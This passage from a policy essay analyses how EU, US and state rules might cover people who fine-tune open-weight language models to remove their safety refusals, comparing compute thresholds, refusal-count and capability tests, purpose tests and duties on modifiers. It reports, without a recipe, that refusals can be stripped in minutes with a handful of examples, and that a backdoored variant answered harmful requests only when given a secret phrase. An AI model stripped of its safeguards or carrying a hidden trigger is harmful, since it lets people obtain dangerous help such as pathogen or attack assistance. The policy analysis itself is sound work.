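The $10 million condition would probably have had little effect at first. In one of its own examples, the Commission assumes that an H100, a widely used AI chip, can manage 989 trillion operations per second at its peak and that training achieves half of that. On those assumptions, 3×10²⁵ operations take nearly 17 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that comes to about $50 million, so anyone over the compute line would have been well over the cost line too. The condition would have begun to exempt people only if computing became about five times cheaper. By the same arithmetic, the 10-million-token fine-tune takes 34 chip-hours and costs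 about $100. (A trillion-weight model doesn't fit on one chip, so the real bill would be somewhat higher.)

The federal government tried a related test in a January 2025 export rule, which it has since withdrawn. The rule restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. For models derived from others, the test was based on the further training as a percentage of compute. Published summaries give different percentages. The number hardly matters for refusal removal, because the rule did not control weights that anyone could already download. It also would not have covered someone who publicly posted a modified copy of an open-weight model, however much compute they had used.

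California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, is a transparency law for the largest developers and has no separate test for fine-tunes. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. For classifying the model, this seems to add a modifier's compute to the original's. But the law puts its duties on a "frontier developer", and a person becomes one only by using, or intending to use, that much compute to train the model.

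A company might take a model trained with 9×10²⁵ operations and add 2×10²⁵ of its own. The total passes 10²⁶, so the result is a frontier model. But on the most natural reading, the company is not a frontier developer, since it supplied less than a fifth of the training. Someone who removes refusals with 6×10¹⁹ operations is even further from being one. If the law instead made everyone who modified a frontier model responsible for it, it would have the opposite problem of covering even the smallest fine-tune, because the model's total would still be above 10²⁶.

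New York's RAISE Act, as amended, largely follows California's approach, so the same reading should apply there. Interpreting a similar bill, such as Illinois' SB 315, requires checking both definitions, because adding a modifier's compute to the model's total does not by itself make the modifier responsible for anything.

### Why regulators chose compute anyway

Training compute is a poor guide to whether a model still refuses harmful requests, but regulators chose it mainly to identify who was building very capable models. They also wanted those developers to know, before they started training, that their models would be very capable.

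A modifier can estimate compute in advance by multiplying the number of chips, the hours they will run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they will achieve. The Commission asks only that the estimate be accurate to within 30%. No one can calculate a model's behaviour in advance this way, so a modifier who had to judge whether a fine-tune would make the model dangerous would have to train and test it first, and might then discover that they should have notified someone weeks earlier. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack (*Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*) that the related 10²³ criterion was fairly straightforward and should be easy for companies to apply. That is a fair claim, but it would be hard to make about a behavioural test.

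Training compute also tracks a model's capability fairly well when developers train from scratch, because it combines the number of weights and the amount of data, and more of either generally makes a model more capable. It is a much weaker guide for fine-tuning, where a small amount of well-chosen data can have more effect than a large amount of ordinary text. The Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy" for capabilities and leaves room to change its approach.

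The one-third threshold benefits small firms most. On the same price assumptions as before, crossing it for the trillion-weight model would cost about $67 million in computing alone, and a company that can afford that can also afford the paperwork. The threshold is therefore a reasonable answer to the worry that regulating every fine-tune would overwhelm small developers, but it also means that the rule on modifiers applies to almost no one for now. The Commission thinks few modifications currently meet its criterion and describes it as "primarily forward-looking", because it expects modifiers to use more compute over time.

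Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, defend compute thresholds as a usable starting point. They concede that the thresholds are crude, but they think alternatives such as test scores or the number of weights are crude too, and that a clear number is worth having until researchers agree on something better. They were discussing the threshold for general-purpose models, where an error means that a firm writes too much or too little documentation. Their defence is less persuasive for refusal removal, because the threshold is wrong in the same direction every time.

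Compute counts also leave out some things, such as distillation, in which someone trains a model to imitate a stronger one's answers. The Commission does not require developers to count the compute that went into the stronger model, so a modifier could transfer a good deal of ability with a fraction of the original compute. Hacker and Holweg would address this separately from the threshold, by presuming that a model distilled from a very capable one has inherited its capabilities.

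### Refusal removal as a change in systemic risk

The one-third threshold is only indicative, and the standard it is based on lists systemic risk separately from capabilities. A regulator could therefore argue that removing a very capable model's refusals significantly changes its systemic risk, however little compute the removal took. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable harm to public health and safety, and a capable model that helps with a pathogen seems more likely to cause such harm than one that refuses. The Commission also accepts that each case needs its own assessment.

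Hacker and Holweg give a good reason why some kinds of fine-tuning must make the modifier a provider. In their example, an organisation fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. If only original developers can be providers, neither the organisation nor the original developer, which didn't do the fine-tuning, has a duty to assess the new risk. But this fine-tuning would use far less compute than the one-third threshold, so a compute threshold alone would leave that gap open. Hacker and Holweg propose combining a compute threshold with a check on whether the modification introduces or amplifies risk.

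The argument from systemic risk is legally available, but the Commission's reasoning makes it hard to win. The Act ties systemic risk to a model's high-impact capabilities, and removing refusals adds no capability. When a developer argues that its model should not be in the systemic-risk class, the Commission refuses to consider safeguards because, in its view, a capable model poses the risk with or without them. A modifier can therefore reply that removing refusals changes nothing the class is meant to measure. But in later answers the Commission describes the risk of a model with safeguards as "(acceptable)", which implies that removing them could make the risk unacceptable. A regulator could call that a significant change without contradicting the classification rule.

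A bigger obstacle is that developers of open-weight models can easily foresee refusal removal in 2026, when thousands of examples are online. The Commission justifies putting safety duties on a large-scale modifier partly because the original developer could not have foreseen the new risk. That reasoning gives much more support to making the original developer plan for refusal removal than to treating the modifier as the maker of a new model.

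Modifiers below the one-third compute threshold could also complain, with some justification, that the Commission had told them they would not count as providers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than one-third of the original compute. The guidelines are less categorical and call the threshold indicative, but they give no exceptions to it, whereas they give exceptions in both directions for the 10²³ criterion. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a court could still side with the regulator. But it would be hard to defend fining a modifier who had read the FAQ and stayed a factor of 670,000 below its threshold.

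Even if a court accepted the argument, the results would be strange. Someone who spent ten minutes removing a model's refusals would become the provider of a systemic-risk model, with the same kind of testing, reporting and security duties as the company that spent hundreds of millions training it. The school-app builder in Henderson and colleagues' example would presumably become one too, if the app used such a model and fine-tuning had weakened its refusals enough. Models below the systemic-risk class, including most of those that run on an ordinary laptop, would still not be covered. The test would also lose the main advantage of counting compute, which was that people could tell in advance from a compute figure whether they were covered. A regulator who wants to cover refusal removal would do better to write a test for it than to stretch the compute test.

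### Unknown totals and changes made in stages

A relative threshold depends on the original model's training compute, which its developer may never have published. Anyone with an open-weight model can count its weights, so the missing figure is usually the amount of training data. Modifiers who can't estimate the original compute must use the fallback threshold, which can be far stricter. For example, a model with 100 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, took 9×10²⁴ FLOP, which is just below the systemic-risk threshold. A modifier who knows this can use up to 3×10²⁴ FLOP before becoming a provider, but under the fallback the limit is 3.3×10²² FLOP, which is about 90 times lower and less than 0.4% of the original compute.

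The original developer's failure to disclose training compute therefore burdens others, mostly firms doing substantial but legitimate fine-tuning. It doesn't affect refusal removal, because fine-tuning this smaller model on 10 million tokens takes 6×10¹⁸ FLOP, still less than 1/5,000 of the stricter threshold.

Changes by several people are harder to deal with, because the Commission compares a modification with "the original model" but gives no rule for a model that others have already modified. Suppose three people modify a model in turn, and each adds just under a third of the compute used to train the version they received. Each multiplies the total by almost 4/3, so the final total is about 2.4 times the original developer's compute. If "original" means the version each person started from, none of them is a provider, although together they have used more compute than the original developer.

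If "original" means the first model in the chain, and earlier changes count towards the total, the second modifier exceeds the threshold. But so would a later modifier who made only a trivial change, and who would then be responsible mostly for other people's work. This reading also requires a record of how much compute each person used, which people who post models anonymously have little reason to keep. A compromise would be to add up only the changes made by one person or by people working together. This would stop a company from avoiding the threshold by splitting one large training run into several small ones, without combining the work of strangers.

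A model can enter the systemic-risk range without anyone becoming responsible for the change. If someone adds 2×10²⁴ FLOP to the 9×10²⁴ model, the total is 1.1×10²⁵, above the threshold at which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities. The modifier added only 22% of the original compute, so by the indicative criterion they are not a provider and have nothing to notify. The original developer is a provider, but its own model is still below the threshold, and it may not know that the modified one exists.

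## Deciding what is a new model by behaviour, purpose or declared changes

A regulator could decide whether a modified model is new without counting training compute. It could compare the model's behaviour with the original's, ask what the modified model is for, or check whether the original approval already allowed for the change.

| Test | What the modifier submits | What the regulator checks | What triggers a new approval |
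|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Both models, or access to them | How differently they do on the same tests | A difference above a set limit |
| Purpose | A statement of what the modified system is for | Whether that use is on a list of risky ones, and whether an earlier assessment covered it | A move into a listed use, or away from the assessed one |
| Declared changes | A record of the change and its test results | Whether both fit a plan approved with the original | Anything outside the plan |

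### Comparing abilities

The most detailed proposal for a behaviour test is *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), written by outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The experts concede that no objective point marks when an altered model becomes a different one. They describe ways to measure the change and leave the cut-off to policymakers.

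Their preferred method scores each model in four broad areas of ability. A related paper, *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, lists these as attention and scanning, comprehension and expression, conceptualisation and learning, and quantitative and logical reasoning. The testers then add up the differences:

d = |o₁ − m₁| + |o₂ − m₂| + |o₃ − m₃| + |o₄ − m₄|

Here o₁ to o₄ are the original model's scores and m₁ to m₄ are the modified model's. The bars mean that only the size of each gap counts, not its direction. If d is above the limit, the modified model is new.

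One reason for adding the gaps, instead of taking the largest, is that the measure then copes with changes made in stages, which a compute threshold handles badly. Suppose, with invented scores, that one modifier raises a model's reasoning score from 5 to 6 and the next raises it from 6 to 7. Each has moved the model by 1, and the final version is exactly 2 away from the original. (The sums stop matching if a later modifier undoes an earlier one's work.)

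For refusal removal, though, d would be close to zero, because the modified model can do almost exactly what the original could. The virology fine-tune might not count as a new model either, since Pacchiardi and colleagues don't want a model to count as new just because it has become better at a few specific tasks. They note that a change in a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, can change its risk even if its abilities stay the same. They suggest adding propensities to the profile but leave the method to future work, so the proposal doesn't yet measure the change that matters most in refusal removal.

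They also describe a narrower measure called CAPA, for which both models answer the same multiple-choice questions and the tester records the probability each model gives to each option:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The tester calculates the observed agreement by multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option, adding up the results and averaging over all the questions. Chance agreement is the agreement expected between two unrelated models of the same accuracy. A CAPA of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so the modified model is new if its score falls below the limit. The tester can choose questions on a particular subject, such as pathogens, to detect changes that a broad profile would miss.

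CAPA can miss changes in refusals too. Suppose a question has three options, and the original model gives a 97% probability to starting a refusal, 2.4% to A and 0.3% each to B and C. The modified copy never refuses and gives the options 80%, 10% and 10%. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend discarding any probability outside the options and rescaling the rest to 100%. The original's probabilities then also become 80%, 10% and 10%, so the two models look identical. Discarding the rest makes sense for comparing knowledge, but a regulator interested in refusals would want the missing 97%.

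### Counting refusals

A more direct test would count refusals. The regulator could keep a few hundred dangerous requests secret, put them to both the original and the fine-tuned model, and require a new approval if the share answered rose by more than, say, 10 percentage points.

Applied to the figures Qi and colleagues reported in 2023, this test would have caught every deliberate removal except the version that gave harmful answers only when the prompt contained a secret phrase. It would also have caught both models after fine-tuning on harmless data, which raised the share of answers in the most harmful category by 11.5 to 26.3 percentage points. With a limit of 20 points, three of the four harmless-data cases would have passed. That may be reasonable, but one of those three gave answers in the most harmful category to nearly a quarter of the harmful requests.

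Some fine-tuned models should answer requests that the original refused. A hospital poisons unit needs a model that will discuss lethal doses, and a company that tests network security needs one that will write working attack code. If the regulator only counted refusals, both would look like models whose safety refusals had been removed. The regulator could limit the test to requests that few legitimate users need to make, such as how to make a pathogen spread more easily. That would spare the poisons unit but help the security company less, because defenders and attackers make many of the same requests.

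Hacker and Holweg consider a modification insubstantial if it improves the model on several kinds of risk and worsens it on only one, provided the improvements are the ones that matter most for the intended purpose. Changes to a hospital model that reduced dosage errors but made it discuss poisons more freely could therefore count as insubstantial. This is fair as long as the model stays inside the hospital. If the hospital published the weights, anyone could use the model for other purposes, and the intended purpose would be a poor guide to the risk.

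A comparison with the original also favours developers whose models already refuse very little. DeepSeek V4-Pro showed little resistance to the AI Security Institute's cyber tasks, so a modified copy could hardly differ from it by 20 points on such requests. The regulator could avoid this by setting an absolute limit on the share of dangerous requests a model may answer, which the original would also have to meet.

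Hacker and Holweg also want to use comparative testing to decide who is responsible. If a car-insurance chatbot built on a modified model discriminates, they would hold the original provider responsible if the unmodified model also discriminates on the same tests, and the modifier responsible if it doesn't. To make the comparison possible, they propose a voluntary repository where developers would deposit unmodified versions of their models.

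They would add a "consequence scan" to the compute threshold. This is a structured review of whom a change could harm, how badly, and how likely the harm is. If the scan shows a major increase in risk, which they expect to be typical of weight changes that bypass refusals, the modifier takes on a provider's duties. The scan is cheaper than full testing, and they would let small firms work from templates. But modifiers carry out the scan themselves, so it depends on their honesty.

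### What an accurate test would flag

Even an accurate test gives poor results when the thing it tests for is rare. In an invented example, people make 1,000,000 fine-tunes in a year, and 10,000 of these deliberately remove refusals. (Openly labelled copies make up a similar share of models on Hugging Face, just under 1%.) The regulator tests all of them. The test catches 95% of the deliberate removals and wrongly flags 5% of the other fine-tunes.

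| | Deliberate removal | All other fine-tunes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,500 | 49,500 | 59,000 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 940,500 | 941,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 59,000 flagged models, 9,500 (16%) are deliberate removals of safety refusals. If a reviewer needed two working days for each flagged model, the regulator would need more than 500 reviewers, who would spend most of their time on models from people who weren't trying to remove refusals.

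Reducing false alarms would help far more than catching more of the deliberate removals. Even if the test caught every deliberate removal, these would make up only 17% of flagged models. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would leave 14,450 flagged models, about two-thirds of them deliberate removals. A second test could also reduce false alarms, but only if it made different mistakes from the first. If both tests counted refusals, a poisons-unit model that failed one would probably fail the other.

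The example optimistically assumes that the regulator sees every fine-tune. If approval depends on modifiers submitting their own models, people who remove refusals on purpose have little reason to submit theirs. If only a tenth of them do, while everyone else obeys the rule, the test flags 950 deliberate removals and the same 49,500 other models. Fewer than 2% of the flagged models are then deliberate removals, and another 9,000 deliberate removals never reach the regulator.

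### Refusals lost by accident

The 49,500 are false alarms only if the regulator is looking for intent, which a behaviour test can't detect. Some of those models will have lost their refusals through fine-tuning for harmless purposes. If 30,000 of them had, 39,500 of the 59,000 flagged models, or 67%, would have weakened refusals, and the same test results would look quite good.

Williams and colleagues sketch an approach in which someone who modifies an already regulated model has duties if they significantly altered its safeguards "either intentionally or knowingly", or if they have other reasons to believe the change could have raised the risk to an unacceptable level. Henderson and colleagues' school-app builder, who never noticed the safeguards weakening, would probably have no duties under this approach.

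A test based on purpose is fairer to the builder and applies to few people. But a poisoner gets the same help from a model whatever its modifier intended, and someone who removes refusals deliberately can mix in some ordinary data and claim it was an accident. A test based on what the modifier knew also gives people a reason not to check. A firm that measures its model's refusals after fine-tuning may discover that it has duties, which a careless competitor can avoid by truthfully saying it didn't know the refusals were gone.

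It seems better to use the modifier's intent to set the penalty and the model's behaviour to decide what happens to the model. If a fine-tune answers most dangerous requests, the regulator could tell whoever offers it to restore the refusals or withdraw it, with no penalty for an honest mistake. Anyone who kept offering the model after that notice would be doing so knowingly. They would then meet Williams and colleagues' condition, and the regulator would not have to prove what they intended when they trained it. But the notice would not affect copies that other people had already downloaded.

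### Purpose, and Article 25 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act already uses a purpose test to identify high-risk systems. These include software used in hiring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and safety components of some regulated products. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy.

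Under the text in force since July 2026, reproduced in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, someone else becomes the provider if they

- put their own name or trademark on a high-risk system,
- substantially modify a high-risk system that remains high-risk, or
- change the purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the purpose the provider had assessed. The modified system then needs a new assessment, although under EU guidance on product rules the provider need not repeat tests on parts the change doesn't affect.

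CERRE, a European think tank on regulation, works through some cases in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). In one, a retailer buys a system assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's staff start using it to decide promotions, feed it attendance records and performance reviews, and add a feature that analyses applicants' videos. These changes are probably a substantial modification. If the staff only lower the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's own settings, it is unclear whether that is a substantial modification, although the risk may change.

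In another of CERRE's cases, a company uses a general-purpose chat system to build a tool that ranks CVs. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though nobody changes the model. The outcome is less clear when employees in a personnel department use a general assistant to summarise CVs and then rank the candidates themselves. CERRE worries that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. Microsoft and Apple, which supported the series, presumably share that concern. Hacker and Holweg are stricter on a similar case. They say a company that runs even a few candidates through ChatGPT for initial screening becomes a provider at once, even if a person checks the result.

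The purpose test is poorly suited to refusal removal. Removing a model's refusals leaves it as general-purpose as before, and making a weapon isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which covers things that employers, schools and police forces do openly. Article 25 also applies to systems, such as a chatbot with its interface, and not to weights alone. Hacker and Holweg would extend it to models by analogy, but no court has yet ruled on this.

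Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a system's purpose depends on how its provider presents it overall, and excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the rest of the presentation promotes them, according to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, on the blog datalawgy. On a literal reading, someone who marketed a chatbot without refusals as suitable for everything might become the provider of a high-risk system. They would then have to address fairness in hiring, but would have no new duty concerning pathogens.

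A regulator could write a purpose test specifically for refusal removal, much as the UK government proposed an offence for AI models made to produce child abuse images. The test could treat a label such as "uncensored" as a statement of purpose. It would take little work to apply and raise few false alarms, since thousands of uploaders now use such labels. They would probably stop using them once the labels had legal consequences.

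Wording elsewhere in EU product law suits refusal removal better. CERRE cites Commission guidance under which an unforeseen change that raises a product's level of risk can make it a new product. Under draft guidance on the EU's cybersecurity rules for digital products, the question is whether a software update makes new kinds of attack possible or a known risk more likely. If the original assessment counted refusals as a protection, removing them would raise the risk. The difficulty, according to CERRE, is that general-purpose systems usually have no initial assessment to compare against. A licensing scheme for models would provide that assessment.

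Copying Article 25 itself for refusal removal could have the awkward side effect of shifting responsibility for a modified copy from a large developer to someone anonymous. Under the article, when someone else becomes the provider of a system, the original provider stops being responsible for that system. It must still supply documents, information about known failure modes and access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody was to turn the system into a high-risk one.

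None of this has been tested in practice because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products (William Fry, *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, 2026).

### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration can approve some changes to medical software in advance. Under a power Congress granted in 2022, it reviews a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one and what results the new version must achieve, and assesses the benefits and risks. After approval, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again if it follows the plan. A change outside the plan may need a fresh review.

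For example, the maker of software that looks for strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, on condition that it still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test images. The maker can release a retrained version that meets this condition, but if the version falls short, the maker has to keep working on it or go back to the regulator.

The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning in use. Changes that the provider determined in advance and covered in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications. CERRE shows the limits of this rule with a hospital example. One system estimates how risky surgery is for each patient, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. When the maker of the first system improves it within an approved plan, the meaning of its estimates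 changes slightly, and the alarm may work less well even though nobody has changed it.

A plan for a language model could take the same form. The original developer might declare that others may fine-tune the model on medical or legal text only if they rerun a set of dangerous requests and the share the model answers rises by no more than two percentage points. Williams and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that the developer's licence should state which modifications are prohibited and when a modifier has probably exceeded the safety margin, or "buffer", in the original assessment.

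If the plan listed safe kinds or amounts of training, a modifier could check the list without testing anything, but such lists would be hard to draw up. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for calculating in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will arrive soon. Williams and colleagues say it may be impossible to separate data relevant to biological weapons from general biology, and almost any list of permitted data would have included the harmless datasets used in the 2023 experiments.

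So the plan would have to rely on the test at the end, which brings back the problems of counting refusals. But a firm fine-tuning a model for doctors would still know the pass mark before it started, and wouldn't have to wait for the regulator if it passed. The regulator would also review one plan for each original model instead of every fine-tune, which makes this the most practical of the three tests for modifiers who want to comply.

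The FDA's plans depend on a manufacturer that holds the approval, makes the changes itself and can lose permission to sell. The developer of an open-weight model can write a careful plan but cannot make strangers who modify the model follow it.

### Aircraft and altered drugs

Williams and colleagues look at two other industries that have long dealt with people who modify approved products. In the US and Europe, a company that wants to change a certified aircraft design, for instance by adding winglets to save fuel, needs a supplemental type certificate. It must test how the change affects the whole aircraft, not just whether the winglet is sound. Minor changes, which have no appreciable effect on things like weight, balance or strength, get lighter treatment. A very extensive redesign may need a completely new certificate.

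Drug regulators also sort changes by risk. In the EU and UK, a manufacturer can make a small adjustment to its process and notify the authorities, but it needs prior approval for a change that could affect safety, quality or efficacy. A company that wants to sell a generic drug has to show that the drug is equivalent to the original. In the US, for example, the generic needs the same active ingredient, strength and dosage form.

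Williams and colleagues suggest that a modifier could similarly have to show that a model still meets the original's safety benchmarks, with major changes going back for approval. Sorting changes by their effect and testing the whole modified product would both work well for AI models. Minor changes are harder to identify. An engineer can often judge from the weight and position of a new part that it won't matter much, but ten training examples can remove most of a model's refusals. An equivalence test could also miss the removal of refusals. If the regulator compared models by ability, as it compares generic drugs by active ingredient, a copy without refusals would pass because it has the same abilities as the original.

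A larger difference is who makes the changes and why. Aircraft modifiers and drug manufacturers are identifiable businesses that inspectors can visit. They want the certificate because without it airlines can't legally fly the modified aircraft and pharmacies can't stock the drug. Someone who removes refusals to help a poisoner gains nothing from a certificate, because the poisoner doesn't need one to use the model.

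Modified models also differ from modified aircraft and unapproved drugs in that copying them costs almost nothing and no authority can recall the copies. Under a certificate for winglets, a workshop has to modify each aircraft separately, and the authorities can ground those aircraft if the design proves faulty. An unapproved drug costs money to make and ship.

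## Putting duties on the people who modify models

The simplest argument for regulating people who modify AI models is that whoever changes a model should have to show that the change is safe, even if the developer already showed that the original was. Aviation already applies this rule to changes to certified designs.

If the law binds only the original developer, a stranger who removes an approved model's refusals breaks no rule, and the regulator has no one to give an order to. Williams and colleagues consider this a serious weakness of rules that stop at the original developer. They also point out a loophole for companies: a developer forbidden to train on certain data could set up a subsidiary to fine-tune the finished model on exactly that data. (The law could close this one by holding responsible whoever has economic control of the work.)

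Hacker and Holweg justify duties on original developers with a principle from the economics of law, that a duty should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. One company can add a safeguard at the source so that a thousand others don't have to. This seems right for most risks, but deliberate refusal removal looks like an exception. The developer of an open-weight model can't reliably prevent it without withholding the weights, while the modifier can prevent it at no cost by leaving the refusals in place.

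Modifiers can also foresee some risks better than the original developer. A company that fine-tunes a model for one industry knows what its customers will ask, and the original developer can't study every such use in advance. But the modifier may know little about how the original was trained, and a customer of a paid fine-tuning service may lack the access needed to repair what it has damaged. Williams and colleagues therefore think that duties on modifiers might have to be accompanied by rules requiring original developers to share their documentation.

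### Choosing which modifiers to cover

Williams and colleagues say a criterion for narrowing the rule should track risk closely, be easy to measure, be hard to game and not cover too many people. Their appendix lists 15 candidates, each with at least one drawback. The table lists ten of them, and its last column shows how each would apply to someone who spends ten minutes removing an open-weight model's refusals and posts the result.

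| A modifier is covered if... | Main drawback, according to Williams and colleagues | Would it cover the ten-minute modifier? |
|---|---|---|
| It has many staff or high revenue | Poor guide to risk | No |
| It controls the model's weights | May seem to penalise open models | Yes, with everyone else who fine-tunes one |
| The modification cost a lot | Misses cheap changes, and people can stop just below the line | No |
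| It altered safety features | Ignores how far they changed | Yes |
| It used data on biological or similar weapons | Hard to separate from ordinary biology | Only if the data included some |
| The model became more capable | Nobody can tell until afterwards | No |
| It released the model for open-ended use | Misses risky models released in other ways | Yes |
| The original used a lot of training compute | Ignores what the modifier did | Yes, if the original was large enough |
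| The original developer permits risky changes | Covers even people who make minor ones | Only if the developer's terms allow them |
| The original developer can't monitor changes | May seem to penalise open models | Yes |

Most of the criteria that cover someone who removes a model's safety refusals also cover many harmless modifiers. The criterion about safety features is the closest fit, but fine-tuning on harmless data can alter those features too.

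Williams and colleagues combine several criteria in the approach outlined earlier. It covers people who modify a regulated model if they knowingly make a significant change to its safeguards or have other reason to believe the risk could have become unacceptable. Such reasons include a warning from the original developer, a clear gain in ability on tasks used in high-risk fields, or heavy use of compute.

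They suggest that a regulator might initially set the compute threshold for modifiers as high as 10% of the threshold for original models. If the threshold for original models were 10²⁵ FLOP, as it is for the EU's systemic-risk models, the threshold for modifiers would be 10²⁴ FLOP. The 10-million-token fine-tune in the earlier worked example used about 1/17,000 of that. Someone who deliberately removed refusals with that fine-tune would still be covered, because the condition about safeguards has no compute minimum.

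A covered modifier would have to register with the authority and describe the original model, the changes and the intended use. It would also have to show either that the risk is still acceptable or that something else now contains it, such as new safeguards or a restricted environment. A company that removed refusals to test its own network defences could meet this second duty by keeping the model on its own machines, but someone who posted the weights for anyone to download probably couldn't. Williams and colleagues would also allow an exemption where the original developer has shown that the model can't pose an unacceptable risk even without its safeguards.

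They recommend phasing this in, starting with voluntary guidance and then adding duties on original developers to plan for modification. Meanwhile, they want governments to watch for harm involving modified models. If enough harm occurs despite those steps, they think it would strengthen the case for direct duties on modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

Waiting for evidence is reasonable for fraud or fake pornography, which produce many small cases to learn from. It is riskier for biological weapons, where the first clear case could be a catastrophe. Williams and colleagues found verifiable examples of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce" and suspected this was partly because it is so hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. If so, a government could wait for years without seeing the evidence that would trigger regulation.

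### Sharing the work with the original developer

Hacker and Holweg propose federated compliance, in which everyone who shaped a model is responsible for their own part of it. The original developer tests the unmodified model under general conditions, with standard benchmarks. The modifier then repeats those tests on the new version and adds tests for the setting where people will use it.

One of their examples is a chatbot whose makers tuned it on human feedback but left out psychological warning signs, so it sometimes gives dangerous advice to people in distress. The tuning introduced this fault, so the original developer's tests could not have found it, but a modifier who tested sensitive conversations before release might have.

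Anyone who makes a substantial change to a model would have to evaluate, before releasing it, whether the change significantly alters the risks to public safety, fundamental rights or the stability of society. Removing refusals by changing the weights would normally count as substantial. Anyone who makes a minor change would only have to review the possible consequences internally and write some documentation, and would face ordinary civil liability if something went wrong.

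An evaluation proportionate to the change is much easier to justify than the full duties of a systemic-risk provider when someone has spent ten minutes modifying a model. But someone who has just removed a model's refusals already knows roughly what the evaluation will find, and a duty to evaluate doesn't forbid publication. The proposal is more useful for firms that weaken a model's safeguards by accident.

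Hacker and Holweg also suggest a voluntary register where modifiers would record the main features of their models. They hope registering would show that a modifier is responsible and let people share safety findings. It might well do both among companies with a reputation to protect, but neither benefit would matter much to people who post models under invented names.

### Five duties, from records to a ban

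A regulator could ask modifiers for anything from a note in a file to a promise not to publish.

**Keeping records** is the lightest duty. Williams and colleagues borrow the idea from EU food law, which requires every business to know who supplied its products and who bought them, so that inspectors can trace a contaminated ingredient. A modifier would similarly record the original model and how they changed it. Most companies would comply, as would most academics, who have to describe their methods anyway. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) calls the EU's existing duties on providers of general-purpose models, which include keeping technical documentation, manageable. Hobbyists would often forget, and a modifier helping a poisoner would keep no records or refuse to hand them over.

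Even incomplete records would help with the evidence problem. After an incident involving a commercial product, investigators could trace the product to its underlying model and find out whether someone had weakened its safety refusals. They could do much less with a model file from an anonymous account, because anyone who copies a model can leave out its records.

**Notification** means telling the authority about a modification. In one version listed by Williams and colleagues, anyone planning to modify a model above a compute threshold would register first. Companies and universities would comply if the form were short, and some hobbyists might too, but most anonymous uploaders would not. People who didn't know they had weakened a model's refusals couldn't report it, so their notices would be misleading.

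The EU gives providers of systemic-risk models two weeks to submit a notice, while one developer of refusal-removal software claims to have removed the refusals from a new Google model within 90 minutes of its release. If a notice arrived on the last permitted day, thousands of people might already have the modified model. The regulator could still use the notices to see which original models people modify most, which would help it decide which ones to test. The register would have to be confidential, because a public one would help people find models without refusals.

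Accidental modifiers gain most from **testing**. The school-app builder in Henderson and colleagues' example would discover the weakened safeguards by running a few hundred dangerous requests through the model before launch. Williams and colleagues suggest that a modifier might only have to show that the model remains within the original's safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use). That is far less work than writing a new safety case.

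Firms with paying customers would generally comply, especially if the regulator offered an automated test. The regulator would have to run the test itself, since modifiers who had the questions could train their models to pass. Someone who removed refusals on purpose would skip the test because they would learn nothing from it. Williams and colleagues also worry that the quality of safety cases could suffer if full ones were commonly required, because there may not be enough experts to write them or enough regulators to read them closely.

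**Approval** adds a wait for permission. The modifiers most likely to apply are those whose customers demand it, such as suppliers to hospitals and banks, and they rarely worry regulators. A start-up might give up on its product or ignore the rule, and someone deliberately removing refusals would expect to be rejected and wouldn't apply. Approval would catch some careless companies, but a compulsory test with a published pass mark would catch most of them without the wait.

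**A ban on publishing** would forbid anyone from releasing a copy of a regulated model after knowingly removing its refusals. Obeying it would cost nothing and require no advance review. Companies and most academics would comply, and so, probably, would a fair number of the hobbyists who now label their uploads openly. The UK's proposed offence for models made to produce child abuse images works similarly.

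How much such a ban achieves depends on how many people want to publish. Suppose n people are able and inclined to post a copy of a new model without refusals, and each ignores the ban with probability p. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one copy appears is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 20 such people and one in ten ignoring the ban, the chance is 88%. If only one in a hundred ignores it, the chance falls to 18%, which would be a real success. But a famous model might attract 200 people, and then even one in a hundred gives 87%. So the ban could keep modified copies of obscure models off the internet while failing for the capable, well-known ones that matter most. (The decisions aren't really independent either. If most people hold back, whoever does publish gets all the attention, which some of them want.)

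Having fewer copies of modified models in obvious places would stop some people who act on impulse. It wouldn't delay a determined person much, since journalists removed a model's refusals themselves in less than ten minutes.

### How much work reviewing would take

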